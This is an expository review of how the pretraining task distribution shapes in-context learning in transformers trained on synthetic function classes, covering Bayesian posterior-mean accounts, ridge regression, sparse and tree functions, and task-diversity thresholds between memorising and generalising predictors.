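# How the pretraining task distribution shapes what transformers learn to do in context: evidence from synthetic function classes

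## Training a transformer to learn functions from examples

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to work out a task from examples in its input while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The term became common with large language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, applied it to tests whose prompts held as many worked examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Given a much shorter prompt of this kind, such as "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", the model continues with "dog".

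Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that in such a case the model may have learned a new task from the examples, or the examples may only have steered it to one of the many tasks it already knew. For a few French nouns, the second explanation is hard to rule out. Nobody can list all the tasks that occur in a web-sized body of text, so with a language model it tends to remain unclear which of the two happened.

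Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch using only small numerical prediction problems generated by a formula, with no language. This let them know exactly which problems went into training. A large literature has grown out of this setup, much of it on how the choice of training problems determines the procedure that the finished model applies to the examples in its prompt.

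### One prompt

Suppose a hidden rule turns two numbers into one by a weighted sum, y = w·x, and the prompt is

(1, 1) → 1, (2, 1) → 3, (0, 3) → ?

Two examples are enough to determine the weights. They must sum to 1, and twice the first weight plus the second must equal 3, so w = (2, −1) and the answer is −3.

Without the second example, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data, and the best guess depends on which weights were likely to begin with. If both weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the guess with the smallest expected squared error uses the shortest vector that fits, (0.5, 0.5), and predicts 1.5. If the weights were always whole numbers, the best guess would be different. These starting expectations are called a prior, meaning the probabilities that a predictor assigns to tasks before it receives the prompt.

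A *task* is the function that generates all the examples in a prompt, here the linear function with weight vector (2, −1). A *function class* is a set of tasks with the same form, such as all linear functions of two inputs. The experimenter draws the training tasks from the *pretraining task distribution* and the x's from a separate input distribution.

### The procedure

Garg and colleagues used linear functions of 20 inputs in their main experiment. They also applied the same method to sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks.

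1. Draw a function. Sample 20 weights independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Together they form w.
2. Draw inputs. Sample x₁, x₂ and so on from the same kind of bell curve, each a list of 20 numbers.
3. Form the sequence. Compute each yᵢ = w·xᵢ and write the pairs out in a row: x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …
4. Predict every y from what precedes it. At the position of xᵢ the model outputs a guess for yᵢ, with access only to xᵢ and the earlier pairs.
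5. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error of those guesses, then start again with new functions and new inputs.
6. After training, freeze the weights and test on prompts from freshly drawn functions.

Written out, training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(M_{\theta}(P^{i})-f(x_{i+1})\Big)^{2}\right]$$

where M is the model, f is the function behind the prompt P, and Pⁱ is the first i pairs followed by the next input. The expectation averages over random functions and random inputs. A single prompt poses the problem at every length at once, from no examples (i = 0) up to k, and the transformer answers all of them in one pass.

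The formula measures only how well the model predicts on average over the prompts that the experimenter chose to generate. It doesn't specify regression or any other method of solving for w. Because the expectation is taken over the pretraining task distribution, changing that distribution can change which prediction rule is best.

The model used a small version of the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and 9.5 million parameters. Because language models take in word fragments rather than numbers, Garg and colleagues padded each y with zeros to the length of an x, then used a learned linear map to convert each x and padded y into a 256-dimensional vector. They converted the model's output back into one number by taking its dot product with a learned vector. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts each, for a total of 32 million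 functions, and took about seven hours on a single graphics card.

Training also began with easier problems. At first, each prompt had 11 pairs, and all but five coordinates of every input were set to zero. Every 2,000 steps, the inputs gained one more nonzero coordinate and the prompts gained two more pairs, until they reached 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. On the problem with 20-coordinate inputs, models trained without this gradual increase ended up about equally good, so here it mainly shortened training.

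Learning happens at two levels in this scheme, which *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes as an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training, which changes the weights over many prompts. The inner loop happens in the network's activations during a single prompt, and what it learns is lost when the prompt ends. It acts as a learning algorithm, taking in data and producing predictions. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) notes that ordinary least squares would also count as an in-context learner. The transformer is unusual because its algorithm is produced by optimisation over prompts rather than designed by a mathematician.

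### How well it works on linear functions

Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by 20, the number of inputs, so a predictor that always answers zero scores 1.

Least squares is the natural baseline. It finds weights that fit the examples and, if several sets fit, chooses the smallest weights. When the examples have no noise and the weights are drawn from a symmetric bell curve, no method does better on average. Each new example determines w along one more direction, so the expected error of least squares falls linearly from 1 with no examples to 0.5 after ten and 0 after twenty, and then stays at 0.

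The transformer followed this curve closely at every prompt length tested. Its error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, averaged over 1,280 prompts. Averaging the answers of the nearest examples did far worse, as did estimating w in a single step by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. The transformer is therefore unlikely to have learned either of these cruder methods.

In a second test, Garg and colleagues held the examples fixed and measured how the model's output changed with the query. If the output is the right linear function of the query, its gradient (the direction in which the output rises fastest) must point along w. The gradient lined up almost perfectly with w once the prompt held 20 examples or more. With fewer examples, it lined up with the part of w that could be determined from them, which is also the part least squares would use.

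A larger model or more training might close some of the gap between 0.0006 and 0, but probably not all of it. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained transformers of up to 64 layers on an easier problem, with five inputs and 20 examples. The deepest levelled off at a squared error of around 10⁻⁸. Plain gradient descent on the same problem reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic, almost a million times more precise. "Comparable to least squares" is therefore a fair description of the transformer's average error on typical prompts, but much weaker evidence that the network carries out the textbook computation.

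### Why retrieval cannot explain it

The model may have stored its training problems and looked up the closest match. It could not have done this with whole prompts, because the inputs of a 40-example prompt alone amount to 800 numbers, and the chance that training included anything similar is negligible. It could more plausibly have stored the weight vectors, since there were 32 million of them and one might well be close to a test function's weight vector.

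Garg and colleagues estimated how much that would help in the best case, where the hypothetical look-up always finds the stored vector closest to the true one, however little information the prompt contains. The error is then the squared distance between the two vectors, divided by 20. They simulated this with 32 million random vectors as the store and 500 new ones as the test functions, and repeated the simulation 20 times. The average error was 0.216.

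Thirty-two million vectors are too few to cover a 20-dimensional space densely. Predicting with a stored vector picked at random would give an average error of 2, which is worse than always answering zero. Using the best of the 32 million would reduce the error to about 0.2, but the trained model's error is 0.0006, about 360 times lower.

The calculation rules out only a model that picks *one* stored vector. The figure of 0.216 does not apply to a model that blends many of them. But a model that uses the examples to set the proportions of the blend, and typically misses by only two or three percent of the usual size of an answer on functions that training never included, is doing regression, using the stored vectors to construct its estimate.

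### New tasks and shifted tasks

All of these test functions were new, but they came from the same normal distribution as the training functions. Garg and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of in-context learning. A model in-context learns a function class up to error ε, with respect to one distribution over functions and one over inputs, if its average error on prompts from those distributions is at most ε. "Transformers can learn linear functions in context" therefore means that they can do so for particular distributions of weights and inputs. Zhang and colleagues refine the definition to allow prompts as long as necessary and add a separate term for error that no number of examples removes.

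When the test departs from the training distribution, it matters which part has moved:

- In a *task shift*, the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. Weight vectors three times as long as usual would be one case.
- In an *input shift*, the test inputs x come from a different distribution than the training inputs, for example one that varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Zhang and colleagues use the statistician's term, covariate shift.

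They also identify query shift, in which only the final query comes from a different distribution than the example inputs. Garg and colleagues tested their linear model under several such changes, with mixed results.

Terminology varies in this field, and one usage can mislead. In the review *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) describe training on a finite list of weight vectors. They call success on the listed vectors retrieval and success on any other vector "true" in-context learning, which they class as out-of-distribution generalisation. But the other vector may come from the same normal distribution as the list, in which case the task is new but there is no task shift in the sense used here.

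### What the setting offers, and what it leaves out

Experiments on language models have often led to contradictory conclusions about in-context learning because the results are sensitive to details of the setup. Maleki and colleagues say this led theorists to look for a more tractable setting, and they call the framework of Garg and colleagues "particularly influential". Its first advantage is that an experimenter can change the number of training tasks, their spread, or the mixture of function classes while keeping everything else fixed.

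The second attraction is that the best possible predictor is often known, so the model's behaviour can be compared with an exact standard. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) uses this approach with noisy examples and a finite list of training tasks, a setting that has two ideal predictors. The *memorising predictor* uses the list as its prior, so it treats every prompt as coming from one of the listed tasks. The *generalising predictor* uses the full distribution from which the list was sampled as its prior. For linear tasks with normally distributed weights and noise, it is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Both predictors have known formulas, and their predictions differ on new tasks, so a researcher can check which one a trained model resembles.

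Turnbull and Simon see something close to a paradox here. When the training tasks come from a finite list, the predictor that memorises the list is optimal for the training objective, so a model that does well on unlisted tasks must have fallen short of that optimum. This tension hardly arises in the original experiment, because every prompt had its own function.

This setting differs from language model training in obvious ways. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, stress that language models train on next-word prediction over natural text, not on exercises for the tasks that people later put in prompts. The synthetic models train on exactly the family of tasks used in the test, always in the same format of x, y, x, y. Shen and colleagues think it misleading to use one name for both abilities. Their objection is serious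 for attempts to explain how in-context learning emerges from ordinary text. It matters less for the narrower question of how a known task distribution shapes the rule a model learns, though the answer to that may not carry over to language models either.

Learning from example pairs is also only a small part of what language models do with a prompt. According to Lampinen and colleagues, models also adapt to instructions, role descriptions and explanations, for example, and continue time series.

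Then there is the assumption that the examples in a prompt are independent of one another, which real sequences seldom satisfy. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, relaxed it in a model with linear attention, a simplified attention layer whose behaviour they could derive exactly. When the examples are correlated and the query is not, the prompt works like a shorter one with independent examples. Their formula replaces the true number of examples ℓ by

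$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

where ρ is the noise variance and k₂ measures the correlation among the examples, with a value of 1 when there is none. With no noise and k₂ = 2, forty examples are worth twenty. When the query is correlated with the examples as well, the error goes down, and standard attention benefits much more than the linear kind.

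## How the training functions set the learning rule

The training objective averages squared error over every prompt the experimenter might generate. It doesn't require the model's answers to different prompts to be related, so one can find the best possible rule by finding the best answer to each prompt separately.

Take a prompt P with some examples D and a query x. Many functions may fit D, so f(x) is still uncertain, yet the model has to output a single number m. The expected squared error of that number is

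$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m)^2\mid P\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid P\big)+\big(m-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid P]\big)^2$$

No choice of m changes the variance. The squared difference vanishes when m equals E[f(x) | P], which is the average of f(x) over all candidate functions, each weighted by its probability given the examples. Statisticians call this average the posterior mean. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

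$$p(f\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid f)\,\pi(f)$$

Here p(D | f) is the probability of the examples if f is the hidden function, and π(f) is the prior. In most uses of Bayes' rule people can argue about the prior. Here they can't, because the experimenter drew the training functions from a known distribution, and π is that distribution. (If it is a finite list, the posterior mean is the memorising predictor.)

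Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, average this identity over all prompts and name its two parts. One part, the posterior variance, is the same for every model, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it. The other, the "Bayes gap", is the average squared distance between the model's answer and the posterior mean. Better training can reduce only this second part.

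### Where the idea comes from

The Bayesian account of in-context learning began with language rather than regression. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs what tends to follow what. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Worked examples in a prompt supply the same kind of evidence, and the ideal prediction averages over concepts:

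$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\,p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\,d(\text{concept})$$

This is the posterior mean's counterpart for words. As examples accumulate, the probability concentrates on the concept they share.

Prompts don't look like training documents. A list of people with their nationalities jumps from a nationality to a new name, which biographies rarely do. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still become optimal with enough examples, provided each example carries more evidence about the concept than these unusual jumps obscure. The proof assumes the model fits its training distribution exactly.

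They also generated artificial text from five concepts and trained small transformers on it. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol from each. The transformers learned in context when trained on this mixture, but not when the training text came from a single concept or had random transitions. They also failed on prompts from concepts left out of training.

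That last failure is expected under Bayes' rule, since a concept with prior probability zero stays at zero no matter how many examples the model sees. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows more generally that if the prior puts positive density on the true task, then under some regularity conditions the posterior concentrates around that task, at a rate that depends on the pretraining distribution.

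### One prompt under two priors

A small case shows how much the prior can matter. The prompt has one noiseless example, x = (1, 0.5) with y = 1, and the query is (0, 1). The correct output is the second weight, w₂, so the best prediction is the posterior mean of w₂. The example implies only that w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1.

Suppose first that both weights come independently from a standard normal distribution (the dense Gaussian prior). The weight vectors that fit the example form a line, and along that line the posterior is a bell curve centred on the point nearest the origin. That point is

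$$\frac{y\,x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}=\frac{(1,\;0.5)}{1.25}=(0.8,\;0.4)$$

and the prediction is 0.4.

Now suppose that exactly one coordinate is active. A fair coin decides which, the active weight is standard normal, and the other weight is zero. Only two weight vectors fit the example, (1, 0) and (0, 2), and their probabilities depend on how readily each coordinate produces y = 1:

- If the first coordinate is active, y = w₁ is standard normal, with density 0.242 at 1.
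- If the second is active, y = 0.5w₂ is normal with standard deviation 0.5. The value 1 is then two standard deviations out, with density 0.108.

The second coordinate is therefore active with probability 0.108 / (0.242 + 0.108) ≈ 0.31, and the prediction is 0.31 × 2 ≈ 0.62.

Under this prior, the true answer is either 0 or 2, never 0.62. A guess of 0 would be exactly right 69% of the time, but its expected squared error is 1.23, compared with 0.85 for a guess of 0.62. So a model trained on dense functions should answer 0.4 here and a model trained on one-coordinate functions should answer 0.62, because each answer minimizes expected squared error under that model's training distribution.

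For some prompts, the two priors lead to the same predictions. After (1, 1) → 1, the single example considered in the previous section, both give average weights of (0.5, 0.5) and hence the same prediction for every query. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use this example, with a slightly different sparse prior, to warn that matching predictions don't identify the prior behind them. They propose having the model generate many long continuations of the prompt and estimating the task from each one. They tried this on a transformer trained on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With an empty prompt, the distribution of estimates closely matched the uniform prior, and after 5 ones and 27 zeros it followed the exact posterior.

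### Why Gaussian tasks lead to ridge regression

Noise changes the best rule in a way that one can write down. Let each weight come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and let each y include normal noise with variance σ². Take the negative logarithm of p(D | f)π(f), multiply by 2σ² and drop the constants. What remains is

$$\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot x_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

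The posterior over w is a bell curve, so its mean is also its peak, the w that makes this expression smallest. That is ridge regression with penalty σ²/τ², and the solution is

$$\hat w=\Big(X^\top X+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\Big)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of X are the example inputs. With a prior variance of 1, the penalty equals the noise variance.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that more noise pulls the estimate closer to zero, while a wider spread of weights gives the data more influence. For the prompt above, the dense prior's prediction becomes 0.5 / (1.25 + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. This is 0.4 without noise, 0.33 when σ² is 0.25 and 0.22 when σ² is 1. As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression becomes least squares, the baseline in the noiseless experiment.

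Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tested this with linear functions of eight inputs. They varied the noise and the spread of the weights, then compared the transformer's predictions with those of ridge regression at several penalties, using prompts with fewer than eight examples, too few to determine the weights on their own. The penalty that best matched the transformer rose with the noise, and for every combination of noise and spread it was the one that minimises the expected error. Matching predictions are better evidence than similar error curves, because two methods can have the same average error and still disagree about individual prompts.

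Models also keep applying the rule they learned in training to prompts it doesn't suit. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, trained one transformer with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and another with 0.5. Each was near-optimal at its own noise level and suboptimal at the other. Garg and colleagues gave noisy prompts to their linear model, which had trained without noise. It followed plain least squares at most prompt lengths and, like least squares, got worse around 20 examples, where there are just enough to fit the noise exactly. A ridge penalty would have helped, but training without noise did not favor learning one.

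Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer with a slightly modified form of attention can carry out least squares, ridge regression or Lasso (a method for sparse problems, described below), given suitable weights. Because the architecture can implement all three, the training data can determine which one the model learns.

### The same network with other functions

Garg and colleagues made the most direct test of this by keeping their 12-layer architecture and changing the function class. They trained a new model from scratch on each of three classes, all with 20 inputs:

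- *Sparse linear functions.* Only three of the 20 weights, chosen at random, differ from zero.
- *Decision trees of depth 4.* Each function asks four yes-or-no questions in turn about whether some input coordinate is positive, with later questions depending on earlier answers. It ends at one of 16 leaves and returns the random number stored there.
- *Two-layer ReLU networks.* Each function is a weighted sum of 100 units, and each unit outputs max(0, v·x) for its own random vector v.

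The prompts for trees and networks also grew to 101 pairs. Errors are on the same scale as before, where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

| Functions | Examples | Transformer | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear | 5 | 0.58 | Lasso 0.62 |
| Sparse linear | 10 | 0.09 | Lasso 0.08 |
| Decision trees | 100 | 0.12 | XGBoost 0.62, greedy tree learning 0.80 |
| ReLU networks | 100 | 0.17 | Network fitted to the examples 0.17 |

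Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Plain least squares gets no benefit from sparsity, and its expected error would still be 0.75 after five examples and 0.5 after ten. The same architecture that imitates least squares when trained on dense functions therefore learns a method much better suited to sparse functions when trained on those. Lasso finds its answer by repeated small corrections, whereas the transformer produces one in a single pass.

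The decision tree result looks the most impressive, but it needs the most careful interpretation. Greedy tree learning picks one question at a time, and XGBoost, a widely used program, adds up the predictions of many small trees. Neither method builds in the fact that every question in these trees compares a coordinate with zero. When Garg and colleagues gave both methods only the signs of the inputs, XGBoost's error halved to 0.31 and the greedy method's fell to 0.50. The transformer's error was still much lower, at 0.12, but it had trained on millions of trees from exactly the test distribution. The result is therefore good evidence that training on a narrow class yields a rule specialised to that class, but poor evidence that transformers are better than XGBoost at learning trees in general. Nobody already had such a specialised rule for these trees, and Garg and colleagues suggest that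 researchers might one day recover new learning algorithms by studying how such models work.

For ReLU networks, the comparison method fitted a new network of the same form to the prompt's examples with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Garg and colleagues then gave linear functions to the transformer trained on ReLU networks. Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100, compared with 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003 for a ReLU network fitted to the same kind of data. The transformer trained on linear functions had an error of only 0.02 after 20 examples. At that point, the errors of the two transformers, which had the same design and received the same kind of prompt, differed by a factor of 17 because of their training functions.

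The ReLU-trained model's ability to do linear functions is not so surprising, because every function in its training had a linear component. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, each function was the sum of a linear function and a part that stays the same when x changes sign. A purely linear function is the special case in which the second part cancels out, which practically never happens in random draws.

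Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, extended the comparison to many more classes, including linear functions whose weights are each +1 or −1. For linear problems, they also queried the transformer at many inputs after the same examples and solved for the weights implied by its answers. The transformer's errors and implied weights agreed with those of the exact posterior mean where it could be computed, and with those of strong specialised methods elsewhere.

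Panwar and colleagues found that any preference for simple functions in their transformers' in-context predictions came from the training functions. Neural networks in ordinary training tend to fit smooth, low-frequency functions first. To test whether the same preference appears in context, they trained transformers on sums of sine and cosine waves. When all frequencies were equally common in training, a model given only two examples made predictions that were spread evenly across the frequencies. When low frequencies were more common, its predictions favoured low frequencies, and when high frequencies were more common, they favoured high ones.

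### How close the networks come to the optimum

These experiments show that the training functions determine which learning rule the transformer uses in context. That rule is the exact posterior mean for some problems but not others.

In easy cases, transformers very closely match the Bayesian predictor for their training distribution. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on flips of coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on flips of coins with any bias from 0 to 1. They tested both on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding difference between the exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

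The sparse linear functions differ because Lasso is not optimal for them. There are 1,140 ways to choose three coordinates out of 20, and four noiseless examples almost certainly rule out all but the right one. The exact posterior mean would therefore make no error from four examples onwards, whereas the transformer's error after five was 0.58. The transformer had clearly learned to exploit sparsity, but its rule was far from the best possible. For many function classes, one can only check whether a transformer agrees with a strong standard method, and that check can miss a gap this large.

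A small gap between a transformer and the optimal predictor can matter more on long prompts. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, used noisy sums of waves, for which the optimal predictor is known, and counted how many examples each method needed to reach a given error. The transformer needed about as many as the optimal predictor for modest accuracy, but often 1.5 times as many for high accuracy. The optimal predictor's error keeps falling as examples are added, but the transformer's excess error doesn't necessarily fall with it, so a barely noticeable gap at ten examples can later make up most of its error. Joo and Klabjan consider this inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning. That may be too strong, since they prove that a model avoids it only if its excess error is negligible, which is difficult but not impossible. Their prompts also ran to 100 examples,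 twice the training length, which may account for part of the inefficiency.

Capacity and training explain some of the shortfall. In noiseless tests by Akyürek and colleagues, only transformers with eight or more layers matched least squares, and a one-layer model came closest to a single step of gradient descent. Panwar and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent may be the best approximation to the posterior mean that a small network can achieve. Feder and Urbanke used a harder problem, in which each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values from two independent random processes and the code changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer models lost about 0.14 bits per symbol compared with a predictor given the true probabilities, which is slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training lost 0.040 bits, compared with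 0.038 for the full Bayesian predictor.

Wakayama and Suzuki measured the Bayes gap directly on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. The gap generally shrank as they trained on more prompts or longer ones. A formula combining the number of prompts and their length accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, whereas neither alone accounted for more than 3%.

The posterior-mean argument is weaker for prompts that training produces less often, and a prompt that almost never occurs in training has almost no effect on the loss. A lower training loss therefore need not bring a model closer to the posterior mean on such prompts. Xie and colleagues tested prompts of this kind, made by joining fragments that seldom appear next to each other in the training text. In one of their comparisons, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older, recurrent type of network) had nearly the same loss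 on held-out text similar to the training text, 1.33 and 1.35. On prompts with 64 examples, the transformer was right 81% of the time and the LSTM 96%.

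## How many different tasks the model must see

By the argument of the previous section, a transformer trained on a finite list of tasks should learn the memorising predictor, which treats every prompt as coming from a task on the list. Such a model would be of little use for tasks that are not on the list. Whether transformers actually learn this predictor depends on how many tasks the list contains.

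Garg and colleagues trained models on 20-input linear functions whose weight vectors all came from a fixed list, with fresh inputs in each prompt. With 1,000 vectors, the model already did better on new functions than always answering zero. With 10,000, its error came close to that of the original model, which had trained on 32 million. Each of the 10,000 vectors appeared in about 3,200 prompts, so the model had many chances to learn the list. Yet its error was lower than a look-up could have achieved, since even always choosing the closest of the 10,000 vectors would have given an error of about 0.5.

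They also limited the number of complete prompts, including their inputs. A fixed set of 100,000 prompts was enough for some learning, and a million gave an error close to that of a model trained without the limit.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, turned this into a systematic experiment. They varied the length of the list from a few tasks to about a million and compared each trained model with both ideal predictors, the memorising one and the generalising one. Their "task diversity" is the number of distinct training tasks, M. (How widely those tasks are spread is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

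### The two predictors

The M weight vectors w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴹ⁾ come from a standard normal distribution, once, before training starts. Every training prompt uses one of them, picked at random, and adds normal noise with variance σ² to each output. The memorising predictor estimates the weights as an average over the list:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(l)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)}$$

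The proportion pᵢ is the probability of task i given the examples. It falls exponentially with task i's squared error on them, so after a few examples most tasks on the list have almost no weight. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor dMMSE, for "discrete minimum mean squared error".

The generalising predictor is again ridge regression, with a penalty equal to the noise variance.

To see how differently the two behave with one input, suppose the list has only two tasks, w = 1 and w = −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The test task, w = 0.5, is not on the list, and every example happens to be x = 1, y = 0.5.

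After one example, task 1's prediction is off by 0.5 and task −1's by 1.5. The exponentials are e^(−0.5) and e^(−4.5), so task 1 has a probability of 0.98 and the estimate is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for a listed task, w = 1, with every y equal to 1.

| Examples | New task 0.5: memorising | New task 0.5: ridge | Listed task 1: memorising | Listed task 1: ridge |
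|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the new task, more examples make the memorising predictor more confident in a wrong answer. It never reaches 0.5, however many examples it sees, because 0.5 isn't on the list. On the listed task, it is almost exactly right after a single example and easily beats ridge regression, so its training loss is lower.

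### What the transformers did

The main experiment used linear functions of 8 inputs, prompts of up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. The "base" model was a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers and 128-dimensional embeddings. It trained for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each, or 128 million prompts in all. That is two million prompts per task with 64 tasks on the list, and about 7,800 with 16,384. Every prompt had new inputs and noise, so the model could memorise tasks but not prompts.

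Raventós and colleagues tested each model on tasks from its pretraining list and on new tasks drawn from the same normal distribution. They measured the model's error and the average squared difference between its predictions and those of each ideal predictor.

When pretrained on up to about 2⁶ = 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It was near-optimal on listed tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With longer lists, it behaved less like the memorising predictor and more like ridge regression on both kinds of task.

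Even a perfect memorising predictor would improve somewhat on new tasks as the list grew, because a long enough list resembles the distribution it came from. But at around 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks, the transformer already did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising predictor was still far behind. In exchange, the transformer had higher error than the memorising predictor on the listed tasks, so it had not minimised its training loss.

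Too little training does not seem to explain this, because more prompts per task pushed the model towards the memorising predictor only when the list was short enough. Raventós and colleagues doubled the batch size to 512 and then to 1,024, with the same lists and the same number of steps. Up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the models towards memorising, and for lists of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks their predictions became less like ridge regression. From 2¹⁵ tasks on, it made the predictions more like ridge regression, on both listed and new tasks.

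The paper's task diversity threshold is the number of pretraining tasks at which the effect of extra training data changes sign. Comparing results from two amounts of training data places it between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks for the base model. Performance on new tasks improves gradually over a wide range of task counts, so the threshold doesn't mark the point at which the model first does well on them.

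Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Three models trained on the same total number of prompts, in batches of 128, 256 and 512, behaved identically, so behavior seems to depend on the amount of data rather than how it is split into batches.

If more data moves models in opposite directions below and above a fixed number of tasks, then with unlimited data the gradual change between them should become abrupt. Raventós and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a phase transition. They are extrapolating from two or three doublings of the data, but this is reasonable because the direction changes so consistently at the same number of tasks.

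They also repeated the experiment with weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The best predictor for these weights has no simple formula, so they used a transformer trained on unlimited tasks as the standard. The threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵.

### Is the model just undertrained?

Raventós and colleagues tested whether models above the threshold would also memorise if trained for longer. They used a smaller transformer (4 layers, 64-dimensional embeddings), whose threshold was lower, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Training it on up to eight times the usual data did not change the threshold.

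Training also progressed differently on the two sides of the threshold. With short lists, the model first approached ridge regression, came closest at some step t\*, and then moved towards the memorising predictor. Longer lists delayed this turn, with t\* growing roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the list a little less than doubled the time. This pattern held up to 2¹⁰ tasks. With more tasks, the model was still getting closer to ridge regression after two million steps, when the run ended, although the formula predicted an earlier turn. Above the threshold, the training curves closely resembled that of a model trained on unlimited tasks.

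This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but two million steps with a shrinking learning rate can't show what happens in the long run. In later experiments by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025), models trained on intermediate numbers of tasks first generalised, then switched to memorising with longer training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) conjectures that this never happens above some critical number of tasks.

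Raventós and colleagues also compared the trained networks directly. They averaged the corresponding weights of two small models, one trained on M tasks and the other on unlimited tasks, and measured the training loss of the resulting network. Averaging models with unrelated solutions usually produces a bad network. The averaged network had a much higher loss than either original model when M was below 2¹³, but hardly any higher from about 2¹³ on, as one would expect if training on that many tasks led to much the same solution as training on unlimited tasks.

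### Is the model's memory just blurred?

Perhaps the transformer still relies on a stored list of pretraining tasks but can't store thousands of vectors precisely. Imprecise copies would cover some of the space between those tasks, and that alone would help with new ones.

Raventós and colleagues tested performance in that space by moving step by step between pairs of listed vectors. They kept the length of the vectors in between at the average of the pair's lengths so that they would not be unusually short. The midpoint of such a path is typically far from anything on the list.

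- With 2⁵ = 32 tasks, the transformer's error matched the memorising predictor's all along the path and was well above that of ridge regression in the middle.
- With 2¹⁰ tasks, it did better than the memorising predictor in the middle but worse than ridge regression.
- With 2¹⁵ tasks, it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint. The memorising predictor still failed there.

To test the blurring idea, they replaced each listed task with a small normal distribution centred on it and worked out the Bayesian predictor for this smoothed prior. They chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. This favours the hypothesis, because a network trained only on listed tasks cannot tune the width this way. The smoothed predictor improved on the plain one, but the transformer still outperformed it when the list had 2¹³ or more tasks.

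So a simple blur isn't enough. Spreading each listed vector out by a variance of ε² gives a prior with variance 1 + ε² per weight, which is always wider than the true one. A model that also pulled the vectors towards zero could avoid this, and with enough blurring and pulling it would become exactly ridge regression. The experiment doesn't rule out such a model, but "imprecise memory" would be a rather strained name for it.

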